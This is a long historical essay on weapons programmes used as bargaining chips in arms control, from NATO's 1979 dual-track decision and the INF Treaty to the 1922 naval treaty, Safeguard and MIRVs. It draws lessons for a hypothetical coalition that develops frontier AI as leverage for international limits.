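On 6 October 1979 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, tried to prevent the decision by offering to reduce the number of medium-range nuclear weapons in the western Soviet Union if NATO deployed no new ones. In August, Floyd had predicted an offer meant to rally Western European opposition, protect the SS-20 programme, and prevent or at least delay the NATO missiles.

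The offer suggests that a programme can have some bargaining value while it exists only on paper. Floyd thought Soviet leaders were uneasy because NATO was preparing to compete in land-based missiles in Europe, where nobody had challenged their advantage before. But Brezhnev was offering very little. He had not said he would stop building SS-20s, so he could have withdrawn old missiles and carried on building new ones. Burr calls the proposal a non-starter for this reason.

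At a meeting on 28 November, Denmark's representative proposed postponing the decision for six months, during which NATO would demand an immediate freeze on the SS-20 and the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber. No other country supported him. The British ambassador called postponement impractical, and his West German colleague warned that Americans might conclude that Europeans were not interested in defending Europe.

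The High Level Group had expected a force of this size to give Moscow "the necessary incentive" for serious talks. At first, the decision had the opposite effect. Two weeks after the vote, The Press' *Soviets reaffirm stand* (1979) reported that Leonid Zamyatin, a Soviet spokesman, had rejected negotiations because NATO's decision had "destroyed the basis" for them. Burr adds that some in Moscow saw the decision as the "last drop" that left them with nothing to lose by invading Afghanistan, which the Soviet Union did that same month. This is only one account, and the invasion had several other causes, but it suggests that the target of a bargaining chip may respond somewhere else.

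### Why governments wanted both tracks

British officials mostly wanted the missiles. In talks with the Americans in October 1978, they said that NATO had a weak bargaining position without long-range forces of its own, and they feared that arms control would become an excuse not to build any. They wanted NATO to settle its full requirements before negotiating. A month later the British representative at NATO warned that "the earlier any negotiation was attempted, the weaker our hand might be." Barton writes that Britain accepted arms control to get the missiles, because the allies would not have agreed to deploy them without it.

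American planners had similar worries. A paper prepared for a White House meeting in April 1979 warned that some allies would try to make deployment "hostage to the outcome" of negotiations. In September, NATO's Special Group, which was responsible for the arms-control track, reported that arms control had to be "a complement to, not a substitute for" new missiles, and that the need for the missiles stood on its own.

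Other governments could not have approved the missiles without an offer of talks. American officials noted in August 1978 that West Germany needed arms control as a "cover" for its support. Anti-nuclear campaigners were putting heavy pressure on the Dutch government. Norway's ambassador wanted NATO to depend less on nuclear weapons and cautioned against letting new missiles obstruct arms control.

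The Dutch came closest to proposing a pure bargaining chip. At the meeting on 28 November, their ambassador suggested that NATO approve limited production of the missiles but decide on deployment only after seeing what negotiations had achieved. David Aaron, who represented the White House, replied that this was artificial and "simply not feasible" because Carter could not ask Congress to pay for missiles that nobody had agreed to deploy.

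An AI coalition would probably face the same objection in its members' parliaments. Legislators are unlikely to approve hundreds of billions of dollars for a system that their government says it hopes to abandon.

### The option of zero

Some governments wanted to keep open the possibility of deploying no missiles. On 6 November 1979 the Dutch representative asked that NATO's main decision paper mention the possibility of arms control succeeding so well that NATO might suspend its plans. He called this a "zero deployment" option and described it as theoretical. The others agreed to include the language as long as the paper put it in "appropriate balance."

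Lutsch calls the result a paradox. Every NATO government except France had formally decided that the missiles were necessary, but together they lacked the political will to rule out trading all of them away. That outcome, which had seemed very unlikely but would be very serious for the alliance, happened in 1987.

West Germany's delegates in both NATO groups had argued firmly against even the possibility of zero missiles. But in mid-September 1979 their government called for a mutual zero, in which NATO would give up its missiles and the Soviet Union would eliminate its own. Schmidt, who had been mentioning the idea since the spring, did not expect to have to accept this outcome because, Lutsch argues, he thought the Soviets would never agree. If they refused, the offer would please his party and NATO would give up nothing.

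Historians disagree about whether Schmidt could have accepted zero missiles. Barton thinks Schmidt's reasoning allowed for it, since with no SS-20s there would be no imbalance to correct. Lutsch thinks Schmidt privately believed NATO needed some missiles in Europe in any case. In May 1979 Schmidt told a visiting American senator, Joe Biden, that "in the end it will be necessary to acquire some hardware." That October he told Brezhnev privately that, after an agreement, NATO might put missiles in countries such as Italy or Britain but none in West Germany, though he said this was not the most likely outcome. These private statements favour Lutsch's reading, but Schmidt may also have made them to keep up the pressure on Moscow.

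Lutsch also cites a West German foreign ministry memorandum, dated the day of the vote, that makes it possible to compare the communiqué with the longer decision paper, which remained secret. The communiqué left out or altered passages on the strategic reasons for the missiles. This may have made the decision easier to defend at home, but it also hid from voters, and perhaps from Moscow, how strongly the planners felt that NATO needed some missiles regardless of the SS-20.

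The mixed motives helped NATO bargain by making its threat to deploy more credible. Because so many officials wanted to deploy anyway, the Soviet Union had good reason to believe that NATO would do so if talks failed, but less reason to believe that it would give up every missile if they succeeded.

### Whose missiles?

The day after the vote, Lord Strathcona, a British defence minister, told the House of Lords that the decision had been "a European matter largely led by this country." Asked who would control the 160 cruise missiles bound for Britain, he said they would be "a wholly American operated system" and that the government did not plan to have a second key, which would have let it block a launch (Hansard, 1979). Lord Wigg, who opposed the decision, complained that Britain would become more of a target without gaining anything for its independent deterrent.

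Strathcona exaggerated Britain's role, but he was right that Europeans had pushed for the decision. *Britain, European Security and the Cold War, 1976–9* (Okamoto 2014) describes Britain as a mediator whose influence was declining while West Germany's grew. It also notes that recent research gives the European allies more credit for the 1979 agreement than older accounts did. The allies put the SS-20 on the agenda when Washington had little interest in it. They also decided whether the missiles could be deployed, because the Americans needed to base them on allied territory.

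The United States did nearly everything else. It designed and built the missiles and would do the negotiating, while the allies would consult with its negotiators through a special committee. This suited Britain, which wanted the talks limited to the superpowers so that its own nuclear weapons would be left out. It also suited West Germany, which refused any share in controlling the new missiles. A West German diplomat had said in 1978 that his country had to be strong enough to beat the Russians but weaker than Luxembourg. Alexander Haig, NATO's outgoing supreme commander, urged Schmidt in June 1979 to reconsider, but Schmidt turned him down.

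The Americans also paid most of the cost. The September planning paper estimated that both kinds of missile would cost about $4.85 billion in 1979 dollars to finish, buy and operate for ten years. NATO's common fund would cover around $164 million of this, for construction. The whole programme would cost less than $25 billion at today's prices, about a twentieth of Leicht's estimate for a frontier AI programme, which the middle powers would have to pay for themselves.

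The decision is therefore a good precedent for preparing a capability while offering to negotiate over it, but a weak one for middle powers doing so on their own. The European allies persuaded a superpower to build something and then bargain with its rival. They could withhold their consent, but they had nothing of their own to trade. A middle-power AI coalition would make its offer to both superpowers at once, without the backing of either. The closest AI equivalent of 1979 would be for European governments to ask Washington to build more powerful systems and offer Beijing mutual limits, and to host those systems in their own countries.

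## From missile deployment to the INF Treaty, 1981 to 1987

The talks that NATO had offered in 1979 opened in Geneva on 30 November 1981. Twelve days earlier, the new American president, Ronald Reagan, had proposed the zero option, under which the United States would cancel its Pershing II and cruise missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and the older missiles they were replacing. Moscow would have to destroy hundreds of missiles in exchange for the cancellation of 572 that did not yet exist, and most analysts expected it to refuse. It did, but six years later it signed a treaty that went even further. Historians still argue about how much the American missiles contributed to that change.

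### The zero option

Critics charged that Washington had proposed the zero option so that Moscow would reject it. Bohlen, Burns and colleagues (2012), in *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, partly confirm this. All four are former American officials, and Burns served on the delegation in Geneva. They write that some supporters knew the proposal might be impossible to negotiate and seemed to back it for that reason. Others reasoned that Moscow would not bargain seriously until NATO deployed its missiles, so NATO might as well choose the position that European voters would like best. The proposal also had a good military case, because it would remove nearly all the Soviet missiles. Reagan liked its simplicity and the prospect of abolishing a whole class of nuclear weapons.

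Opponents in Washington worried that Moscow would never take the offer seriously and the talks would stall. Some also worried that Moscow might accept, because NATO would then lose the step in escalation that the missiles were meant to provide.

The Soviet Union answered with a proposal that counted British and French forces on the Western side, which left no room for new American missiles. Every Soviet offer up to the end of 1983 would also have left no room for them, according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988), a US government history prepared for the Senate.

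| Date | Proposal | New American missiles in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | United States: no missiles of this class anywhere | None |
| Early 1982 | Soviet Union: 300 missiles and aircraft each in Europe by 1990, counting British and French forces | None |
| Mid-1982 | The two chief negotiators, privately: 75 launchers each in Europe | 300 cruise missiles |
| From March 1983 | United States: an equal number of warheads worldwide, anywhere from 50 to 450 | Up to 450 warheads |
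| October 1983 | Soviet Union: about 140 SS-20s in Europe, tied to British and French forces | None |
| November 1983 | United States: 420 warheads each worldwide | Up to 420 warheads |

Paul Nitze, the chief American negotiator, came closest to a compromise. On a walk in the Jura mountains in mid-1982, he proposed a deal to his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, that his government had not authorised. Each side could have 75 launchers in Europe. Each American launcher carried four cruise missiles and each SS-20 carried three warheads, so the United States would have 300 warheads there and the Soviet Union 225. In return, the United States would give up the faster Pershing II, and the Soviet Union would keep no more than 90 SS-20s in Asia.

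Both governments rejected this "walk in the woods" formula. The US defence secretary's office would not accept an agreement that kept American ballistic missiles out of Europe while Soviet ones stayed, and the plan had no support in Moscow. Nitze had taken the risk because he thought NATO needed some kind of agreement to keep its governments and their voters united.

### Protest, deployment and walkout

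Moscow had reason to wait, because if voters forced their governments to refuse the American missiles, the Soviet Union would get what it wanted without giving up a single SS-20. About 300,000 people demonstrated against the missiles in Bonn in October 1981, and two years later roughly a million joined protests across West Germany on a single day. The Soviet Union added more than 100 SS-20s during the talks.

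The governments held firm. Schmidt lost power in October 1982 and his party then turned against the missiles, but his successor, Helmut Kohl, supported them and won the election of March 1983. On 22 November 1983 the Bundestag, West Germany's parliament, voted 286 to 226 for deployment. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks the next day.

That autumn also brought probably the worst war scare since the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Later that month a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported American missiles in flight, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. In November NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83 to practise its procedures for using nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union put some of its nuclear-capable aircraft in Eastern Europe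 on alert. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders really thought an attack was coming.

The Pershing II made such fears worse. Soviet officials said it could reach its targets in five to eight minutes, while NATO's experts calculated 15 to 20. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker (2021), in *The INF Treaty of 1987*, trace the difference to weak Soviet detection equipment, which could confirm a launch only after about ten minutes. The Americans gave the missile's range as 1,800 km, but the Soviets put it at about 2,400 km, which would have been enough to reach Moscow. Soviet leaders' fear of a sudden strike made the missile valuable in a negotiation, but also made them more likely to launch their own weapons by mistake.

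Deployment at first led to more missiles on both sides. After the walkout, the Soviet Union put shorter-range missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, sent missile submarines closer to the American coast, and began building a record number of SS-20 bases, more than ten within a year.

### Gorbachev unties the package

By the end of 1984 the United States had 102 missiles in place, 54 of them Pershing IIs, against at least 396 Soviet SS-20 launchers. That November Moscow agreed to new talks, which began on 12 March 1985, the day after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. The talks also covered long-range nuclear weapons and the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a shield against missiles. Moscow wanted to settle all of these as a package.

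Gorbachev made concessions in stages. In October 1985 he suggested that a separate agreement on the European missiles might be possible and dropped the demand for compensation for British and French forces. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of the century, with the intermediate-range missiles in Europe among the first to go. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, show that this plan came from the Soviet General Staff. Its drafters thought the Americans would almost certainly reject it but expected it to make good propaganda. Gorbachev took it seriously, and by adopting it he trapped his generals into supporting deep cuts. Officials on both sides had therefore drafted offers that they did not expect the other side to accept, but that their own leaders sincerely supported.

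At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev agreed that neither side would keep intermediate-range missiles in Europe and that each could keep 100 warheads on such missiles elsewhere, but only if Reagan accepted limits on his missile shield. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement. On 26 February 1987 the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, decided to "untie the package," and two days later Gorbachev announced that he would sign a separate treaty on the missiles.

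### The second zero

A ban on missiles with ranges of 1,000 to 5,500 km would still have allowed those with ranges of 500 to 1,000 km, in which the Soviet Union had a large lead. Missiles of that range based in Eastern Europe could hit many of the same targets as the SS-20. When the US secretary of state, George Shultz, visited Moscow in April 1987, he insisted on the US right to match the Soviet missiles, and Gorbachev offered to eliminate them instead. Gorbachev included the new SS-23, or Oka, even though the Soviet side said it could fly only 400 km.

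Gorbachev made this concession while Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, was out of the room. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime." In May a West German amateur pilot flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed in central Moscow, which gave Gorbachev an excuse to replace Sokolov. The Americans were right to doubt the Oka's stated range. Savranskaya and Blanton cite a paper for a Soviet meeting that October which puts its real range at up to 600 km with a modification. The paper's drafters advised against telling the Americans.

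If European governments had rejected the second zero, they would have had to accept new American missiles to match the Soviet ones, and they did not want to repeat the 1983 dispute over deployment. NATO agreed to the second zero in June. Japanese officials had objected that Soviet missiles would remain in Asia, and in July Gorbachev agreed to give those up as well.

The last obstacle was the Pershing 1a. West Germany had 72 launchers for this shorter-range missile, while the United States controlled the nuclear warheads. Washington refused to negotiate over an ally's weapons. But keeping them would have left West Germany as the only NATO country with missiles of this range, a position Kohl could not defend at home. On 26 August he announced that he would scrap them once the superpowers had destroyed theirs. The text of the treaty preserved what Bohlen and colleagues call the "polite fiction"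 that the German missiles were unrelated to the agreement.

### What the treaty required

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it took effect on 1 June 1988. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, wherever they were, and gave the two countries three years to destroy them. The National Security Archive (2019) gives the totals.

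| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range (1,000 to 5,500 km) | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter-range (500 to 1,000 km) | 957 | 169 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

The treaty covered missiles and launchers but not the nuclear warheads, which each side could remove and keep.

Earlier agreements had relied mainly on satellites to catch cheating. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of every missile and base, and inspectors visited the sites to check the lists and watched the missiles being destroyed. For ten years after that, they could inspect suspect sites at short notice. Because missiles were based in other countries, the five NATO hosts, East Germany and Czechoslovakia had to sign agreements letting inspectors in.

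The hardest problem was that a factory at Votkinsk made both the SS-20 and the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, and the two had practically identical first stages. This came out only in the last weeks of the talks and could have wrecked the treaty. The two sides agreed to station American inspectors at the factory's gates and Soviet inspectors at the gates of a plant in Magna, Utah. Limits on AI would face a harder version of this problem, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one.

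### What brought Moscow to terms

The United States and the Soviet Union reached no agreement during the four years when NATO's missiles were only a threat. They signed the INF Treaty four years after the missiles began to arrive, so NATO traded away finished weapons. The plan to build them did have some bargaining value, since by October 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was offering to cut the SS-20s in Europe to about 140. But the Soviet government would not make large concessions to stop missiles that European voters might stop anyway. An AI coalition's rivals would have the same reason to wait if the coalition's own parliaments looked likely to cut off funding.

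The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency gives most of the credit for the treaty to American persistence and allied solidarity. The agency had a stake in that account because senators were about to vote on the treaty, but there is Soviet evidence for it too. Savranskaya and Blanton quote Gorbachev, at a meeting to prepare for a summit, describing the Pershing IIs as "a gun pressed to our temple," and he used almost the same image in his memoirs. Moscow also agreed to resume talks before he took power, while the missiles were arriving on schedule, though it also wanted to discuss weapons in space. In 1987, Shultz threatened to match the Soviet shorter-range missiles. The United States had nothing comparable deployed, but the deployments that began in 1983 had given Gorbachev good reason to take the threat seriously, and he gave the missiles up.

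Deployment explains much less about the timing and size of the Soviet concessions. Gorbachev's predecessors responded to the missiles by building more of their own. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador to the United States, wrote that Reagan's belligerence had the opposite of its intended effect.

Soviet military thinking had also been changing for separate reasons. Warsaw Pact plans called for an advance of 150 km a day across Europe. General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that on a nuclear battlefield even 50 km a day would be impossible, and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation poisoning. Removing nuclear weapons from Europe therefore suited some Soviet generals, who expected to keep their advantage in conventional forces.

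The documents from February 1987 contain little about the military threat from the Pershings. In a memorandum on 25 February, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued for untying the package mainly because of American politics. The Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, who would leave office in less than two years. If Gorbachev wanted a larger treaty on long-range weapons before then, he had to get the talks moving with a separate deal on intermediate-range missiles.

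*On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987) records the next day's Politburo discussion. Members talked at length about public opinion, which they hoped to win back after resuming nuclear tests. Gorbachev mentioned the Pershings once, when he discussed what it would take for Western Europe to agree to their removal. At first he wanted to keep the SS-20s as a bargaining chip to delay Reagan's missile shield, and he asked whether he could "sell" them for an agreement on Afghanistan. Dobrynin told him that the Americans wanted neither.

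Until 1983 the protest movement encouraged Moscow to hold out, but it also helped determine what the two sides eventually agreed on. NATO had originally aimed for low, equal limits, but American officials chose zero partly to win over European voters. Allied governments accepted the second zero to avoid asking those voters to take more missiles. Without the protests, NATO might well have settled for limits and kept some of its weapons.

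The treaty probably needed both the deployment and Gorbachev. The deployment ended Moscow's hope of stopping the missiles without giving anything up, and it gave Washington something to trade. It did not make Soviet leaders want to trade, and under Andropov or his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, the two sides might have gone on adding missiles for years. Gorbachev might eventually have cut the SS-20s even if NATO had deployed nothing, since in December 1988 he announced that he would unilaterally cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million troops. But in early 1987 he was still trying to get something in exchange for his missiles, which suggests that he would not yet have given them all up unilaterally. This is discouraging for an AI coalition, because even if it finished its programme, it could not choose who governs in Washington and Beijing.

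### Why Britain and France kept their missiles

By the Soviet count, Britain and France had 162 missiles with about 420 warheads. Andropov's offer of October 1983 would have left the Soviet Union with the same number of warheads on its SS-20s in Europe. Washington replied that Britain and France controlled their own weapons and were not taking part in the talks. Moscow had a reasonable argument for counting these missiles, since they could destroy Soviet cities whoever owned them.

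The Soviet Union dropped its demand over British and French nuclear weapons because Gorbachev no longer thought they mattered. When Sokolov reminded the Politburo of them in February 1987, Gorbachev told him there would be no war with Britain or France. Bohlen and colleagues add that the treaty did not limit the Soviet Union's long-range arsenal. If that arsenal could deter the United States, it could also deter Britain and France, which were much smaller nuclear powers.

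Britain and France benefited greatly from the treaty because it eliminated the SS-20s and they gave up nothing. West Germany, which depended on American warheads, was in a weaker position and had to scrap its missiles even though the treaty did not mention them. Japan had no missiles to trade, but its objections helped turn a European agreement into a worldwide one.

A third country's weapons can therefore obstruct a bargain between two larger powers, because one of those powers can demand compensation for them. If that power later decides the weapons are too few to matter, their owner can keep them but will be offered nothing in return for giving them up. Similarly, Beijing might count a European AI programme as part of the American side and refuse limits because of it.

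### The end of the treaty

The US Senate had approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5, but some strategists thought NATO was giving up weapons it needed. Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, reportedly said that the treaty would leave a choice between conventional defeat and using strategic weapons to defend Europe. This was the old fear of decoupling. Supporters replied that other American nuclear weapons in Europe would fill the gap. Costlow (2024), in *The INF Treaty, Extended Deterrence, and Assurance*, points out that the United States then withdrew or cancelled most of those too, which he thinks has left its allies exposed. He puts much of the blame on continued American enthusiasm for arms reduction after the treaty, but the end of the Cold War better explains most of these cuts.

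Inspections ended in 2001. According to Costlow, American intelligence agencies believe that Russia began developing a banned cruise missile in the mid-2000s. At that time, Russian officials were also talking about leaving the treaty unless other countries joined it. The United States formally accused Russia of a violation in 2014. Russia denied it and claimed that American missile-defence launchers in Eastern Europe could fire banned cruise missiles.

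President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw from the INF Treaty, and it did so on 2 August 2019. The official reason was Russia's violation, but American officials also worried about China, which had never joined the treaty. Costlow puts China's arsenal at more than 1,500 intermediate-range missiles. The treaty had become less attractive to both the United States and Russia as China built up its forces, and limits on American and Chinese AI could weaken in the same way if other countries caught up.

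Vladimir Putin then promised that Russia would not deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. NATO dismissed the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed the disputed missile. Russia ended its moratorium on 4 August 2025. It cited American plans to place Typhon and Dark Eagle missiles in Germany from 2026, according to Millennium Post's *Russia says it no longer will abide by its self-imposed moratorium* (2025).

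In September 2026 the Russian foreign ministry warned that American missiles in Europe, particularly in Norway, would destroy the basis for talks on strategic weapons, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *US Placing Missiles in Europe to Cancel Strategic Stability Talks Prerequisites* (2026). Two months later, Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026) reported that European countries were willing to discuss limits on missile deployments.

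Some strategists want to repeat what NATO did in 1979. Maurer (2019), in *The Dual-Track Approach*, argued that the United States should threaten Russia and China with new missiles and offer to trade them for a treaty that covers all three countries. He thinks the United States could give up the missiles because its strength lies in ships and aircraft, which cheap land-based missiles threaten. Its leverage would come from its allies, since missiles on their territory could reach Russia and China, which have few places from which to threaten the United States in return.

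Maurer considers several ways to do this. Adding missiles to ships and aircraft would be quick, but the United States has always resisted bargaining over those forces because its allies depend on them. Putting American missiles on allied soil would be closest to the 1979 plan, but he calls the 1983 deployment "a near-run thing" and warns that allied governments might not hold firm again. The allies could also build their own missiles. That would save the United States money, but Washington would have to persuade each ally to give up its missiles before completing a deal with Russia or China.

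## American weapons programmes used as bargaining chips

The Pershing II and the ground-launched cruise missile are the best-known weapons the United States built and then traded away. American governments also used other programmes as bargaining chips, or at least said they did. They gave up most of an unfinished battle fleet in 1922 and most of a missile-defence system in 1972, but kept their multiple-warhead missiles, most of their long-range cruise missiles and the Strategic Defense Initiative.

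### Battleships, 1916 to 1922

In 1916 Congress approved ten battleships and six battlecruisers, which were faster than battleships but had thinner armour, to make the US Navy as strong as Britain's. After the First World War, according to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), Americans were talking about a larger programme that would overtake the Royal Navy, and Japan was building eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. Britain had outbuilt Germany before the war but was now nearly bankrupt.

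Nobody had planned the American ships as a bargaining chip, and most were still unfinished when the secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap them at the opening of a naval conference in Washington on 12 November 1921. "The way to disarm is to disarm," he said, and in EBSCO's account the admirals stiffened with shock. He proposed a ten-year halt in building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and told each navy how much to scrap.

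| Navy | Tonnage Hughes proposed to scrap | Capital ships scrapped under the treaty | Ceiling on capital ships (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 845,740 | 30 | 525,000 |
| Britain | 583,375 | 23 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 448,928 | 17 | 315,000 |

The numbers of ships, which come from the article *Washington Naval Treaty*, include some that the navies had planned but not started.

The ceilings gave a ratio of 5:5:3, roughly the existing balance. Japan's planners had wanted 70% of American strength, but the Americans insisted on 60%. As The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* explains, Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the lower figure in return for a promise that Britain and the United States would not strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific.

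Japan also refused to scrap the Mutsu, a battleship that Hughes had counted as unfinished but Japan considered complete. To compensate, the treaty let the United States finish two more ships and let Britain build two new ones. Navy General Board notes that the British ships were the only exception to a ten-year ban on new battleships. A nearly finished ship was much harder to trade away than a half-built one, even at a conference this successful.

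The United States gained equality with Britain and a halt to Japan's programme without paying to complete its own. Congress had grown reluctant to pay for it anyway, and in 1921 the Senate had voted unanimously to ask for talks on cutting naval construction. The navy also converted two of the unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers. The treaty text published by San Diego State University limits total carrier tonnage to 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 for Japan, the same 5:5:3 ratio.

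The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could build. Britain had said it needed 450,000 tons of cruisers to protect its empire, and the others would not agree. All three countries then built cruisers up to the permitted size, and they did not agree on total tonnages until 1930. Japan left the treaty system at the end of 1936.

### Safeguard, 1969 to 1976

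Safeguard was a system of radars and nuclear-armed interceptors meant to destroy incoming missiles. It replaced Sentinel, a plan President Johnson's government had announced in 1967 to protect cities against a small Chinese attack. People living near the proposed Sentinel sites did not want nuclear warheads there. In March 1969 President Nixon moved the first sites to missile fields in Montana and North Dakota and proposed up to twelve in all. Together, the twelve would also give the population some protection.

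The Senate came close to stopping the Safeguard missile defence system. On 6 August 1969 it split 50–50 on an amendment to bar all spending on Safeguard, including research, while allowing work on other missile defences (Voteview, *Key Vote 91st Congress > Senate > Vote 54*). An amendment needs a majority, so this one had already failed when Vice President Spiro Agnew voted, as Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* pointed out, although histories often say his casting vote saved the system. A second amendment that day, also listed by Voteview, would have allowed research but no deployment. It lost 49–51.

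A year later the administration relied more on the bargaining-chip argument. It told senators that approval of additional sites was a necessary bargaining point in the SALT arms talks, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Nixon Wins*. The Senate voted 52–47 against removing $322.2 million for the sites, and about a week later it voted 53–45 against blocking a third and fourth site.

Few people inside the government thought Safeguard would work well. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010) quotes an Army analysis which found that the first two sites would save only 20 of the country's 1,000 Minuteman missiles from an all-out Soviet attack. Each site relied on a single large radar that was easy to destroy. Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, told the White House in 1970 that the system would meet its specifications but contribute very little militarily. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national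 security adviser, complained in January 1971 that the government was "justifying a missile defense which won't work."

Nixon reportedly told the scientist Jerome Wiesner in 1969 that he needed the Safeguard missile defence system as a bargaining chip with the Russians, and he said much the same in his memoirs. Spinardi found nothing in the archives to settle whether this was Nixon's reason, but doubts that it was the only one. Nixon pushed hard to defend the population against China, which made the system harder to get through Congress and would have been a strange choice if he only wanted something to trade. Kissinger had also advised him that a complete ban on missile defences was probably against American interests. The struggle in Congress made Nixon more willing to bargain.

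The American offers were inconsistent. In April 1970 the United States proposed that each side limit its missile defences to its capital, and the Soviet Union, which already had a system around Moscow, promptly agreed. But the administration had not asked Congress for money to defend Washington. That August it offered a complete ban as an alternative, and in 1971 it asked to keep four Safeguard sites against Moscow's one, which Soviet negotiators called "manifestly inequitable." The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 26 May 1972 allowed two sites each, with 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site each.

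In return, the United States got a ban on any nationwide Soviet missile defence and limits on offensive missiles. Moscow had wanted a separate treaty on defences, but Kissinger refused because he thought the United States would lose its means of restraining the Soviet missile build-up. In the spring of 1971 Moscow agreed to negotiate defences and offensive missiles together. The resulting Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for five years, at 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet long-range land-based missiles, according to a history by the U.S. Department of Defense.

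The United States kept one Safeguard site, in North Dakota. The Army declared it fully operational in September 1975, and the House of Representatives voted to shut it down within days. Safeguard had cost more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars.

### Multiple warheads and cruise missiles

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, carries several warheads and sends each one to a different target. The United States began flight-testing MIRVs in August 1968. One of the main justifications was that they could overwhelm the missile defences around Moscow, so a ban on missile defences would have removed much of the case for MIRVs.

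For about two years the superpowers had a good opportunity to ban MIRVs. Satellites and radar could detect flight tests, so each side could verify from a distance that the other was obeying a test ban. After testing ended, nobody could tell how many warheads a missile carried without inspecting it, and Moscow rejected inspections. The United States had flown seven tests of its MIRVed land-based missile by June 1969, planned 21 more over the following year, and finished testing in the summer of 1970.

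Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wanted both sides to freeze their weapons programmes. He warned that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels," much as the 1922 treaty had done with cruisers. Nixon forbade him to propose the freeze.

Senators wanted a ban on multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs), so the White House had to offer something. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, argues that Nixon and Kissinger designed their April 1970 proposal to be refused. It would have banned testing and deployment but not production, which suited the United States because it had nearly finished testing, and it required on-site inspections. The Soviet Union replied with a ban on production and deployment but not testing, without inspections, which would have let it catch up. It might have rejected a serious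 offer too, since it had not raised MIRVs in the first talks and may not have wanted to lock in an American lead.

The 1982 tally in The Christian Science Monitor implies that supporters called MIRVs a bargaining chip at some point. But according to his own records, Nixon privately described MIRVs as the one issue on which "we really want to hold the line," which suggests that he did not see them that way.

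For a while MIRVs gave the United States a large advantage. A White House estimate of June 1972 held that its 1,710 land- and submarine-based missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 for the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them in 1974. It then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force, whose larger missiles could carry more of them. In 1973 Kissinger tried to get Moscow to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept its own. He privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward," and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, rejected it.

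By 1974, American MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at separate targets, gave the United States very little bargaining power. Kissinger considered giving up the B-1 bomber or the Trident submarine programme in exchange for Soviet restraint. That November, at Vladivostok, President Ford and Brezhnev agreed that each side could have 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320, more than half, could be missiles with MIRVs.

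Long-range cruise missiles, small pilotless jets that carry a warhead, helped prevent the Vladivostok outline from becoming a treaty under Ford. Ford and Kissinger did not want to count each missile as a launcher, and the two sides also disagreed about the Soviet Backfire bomber. Cruise missiles were hard to limit because an inspector could not reliably tell a missile's range or warhead type from the outside. Supporters had defended them as bargaining chips too, but by 1982 the United States planned to buy more than 8,500. The Soviet Union introduced its own in the mid-1980s. The INF Treaty later eliminated ground-launched cruise missiles but did not cover those on ships, submarines and aircraft.

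Spinardi notes that both supporters and opponents of weapons systems widely believe that deployment is very hard to reverse once it begins. The United States kept its MIRVs, for example, even though the ABM Treaty removed much of their original purpose. Scoville observed in 1977 that negotiations also usually took so long that technology outran the controls. The United States finished testing MIRVs only a few months after the first formal round of talks began.

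Spinardi thinks a bargaining chip is far from certain to become permanent. Safeguard had an enormous budget, a large contractor and a president who lobbied for it personally, but support for it collapsed almost as soon as it was finished. The Army's missile-defence agency wanted a different design, and Bell Laboratories wanted no more missile-defence contracts. No contract or international commitment made the system hard to cancel. A chip therefore becomes permanent when influential people want to keep it, which heavy spending does not guarantee.

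### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan announced research into a shield against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). SDI explored lasers, weapons in space and interceptors that would destroy a missile by hitting it. None of this was close to ready, but it greatly worried Soviet leaders. They feared a breakthrough in defence, and that tests in space could lead to weapons that attacked from there, according to RRCHNM, a history centre at George Mason University.

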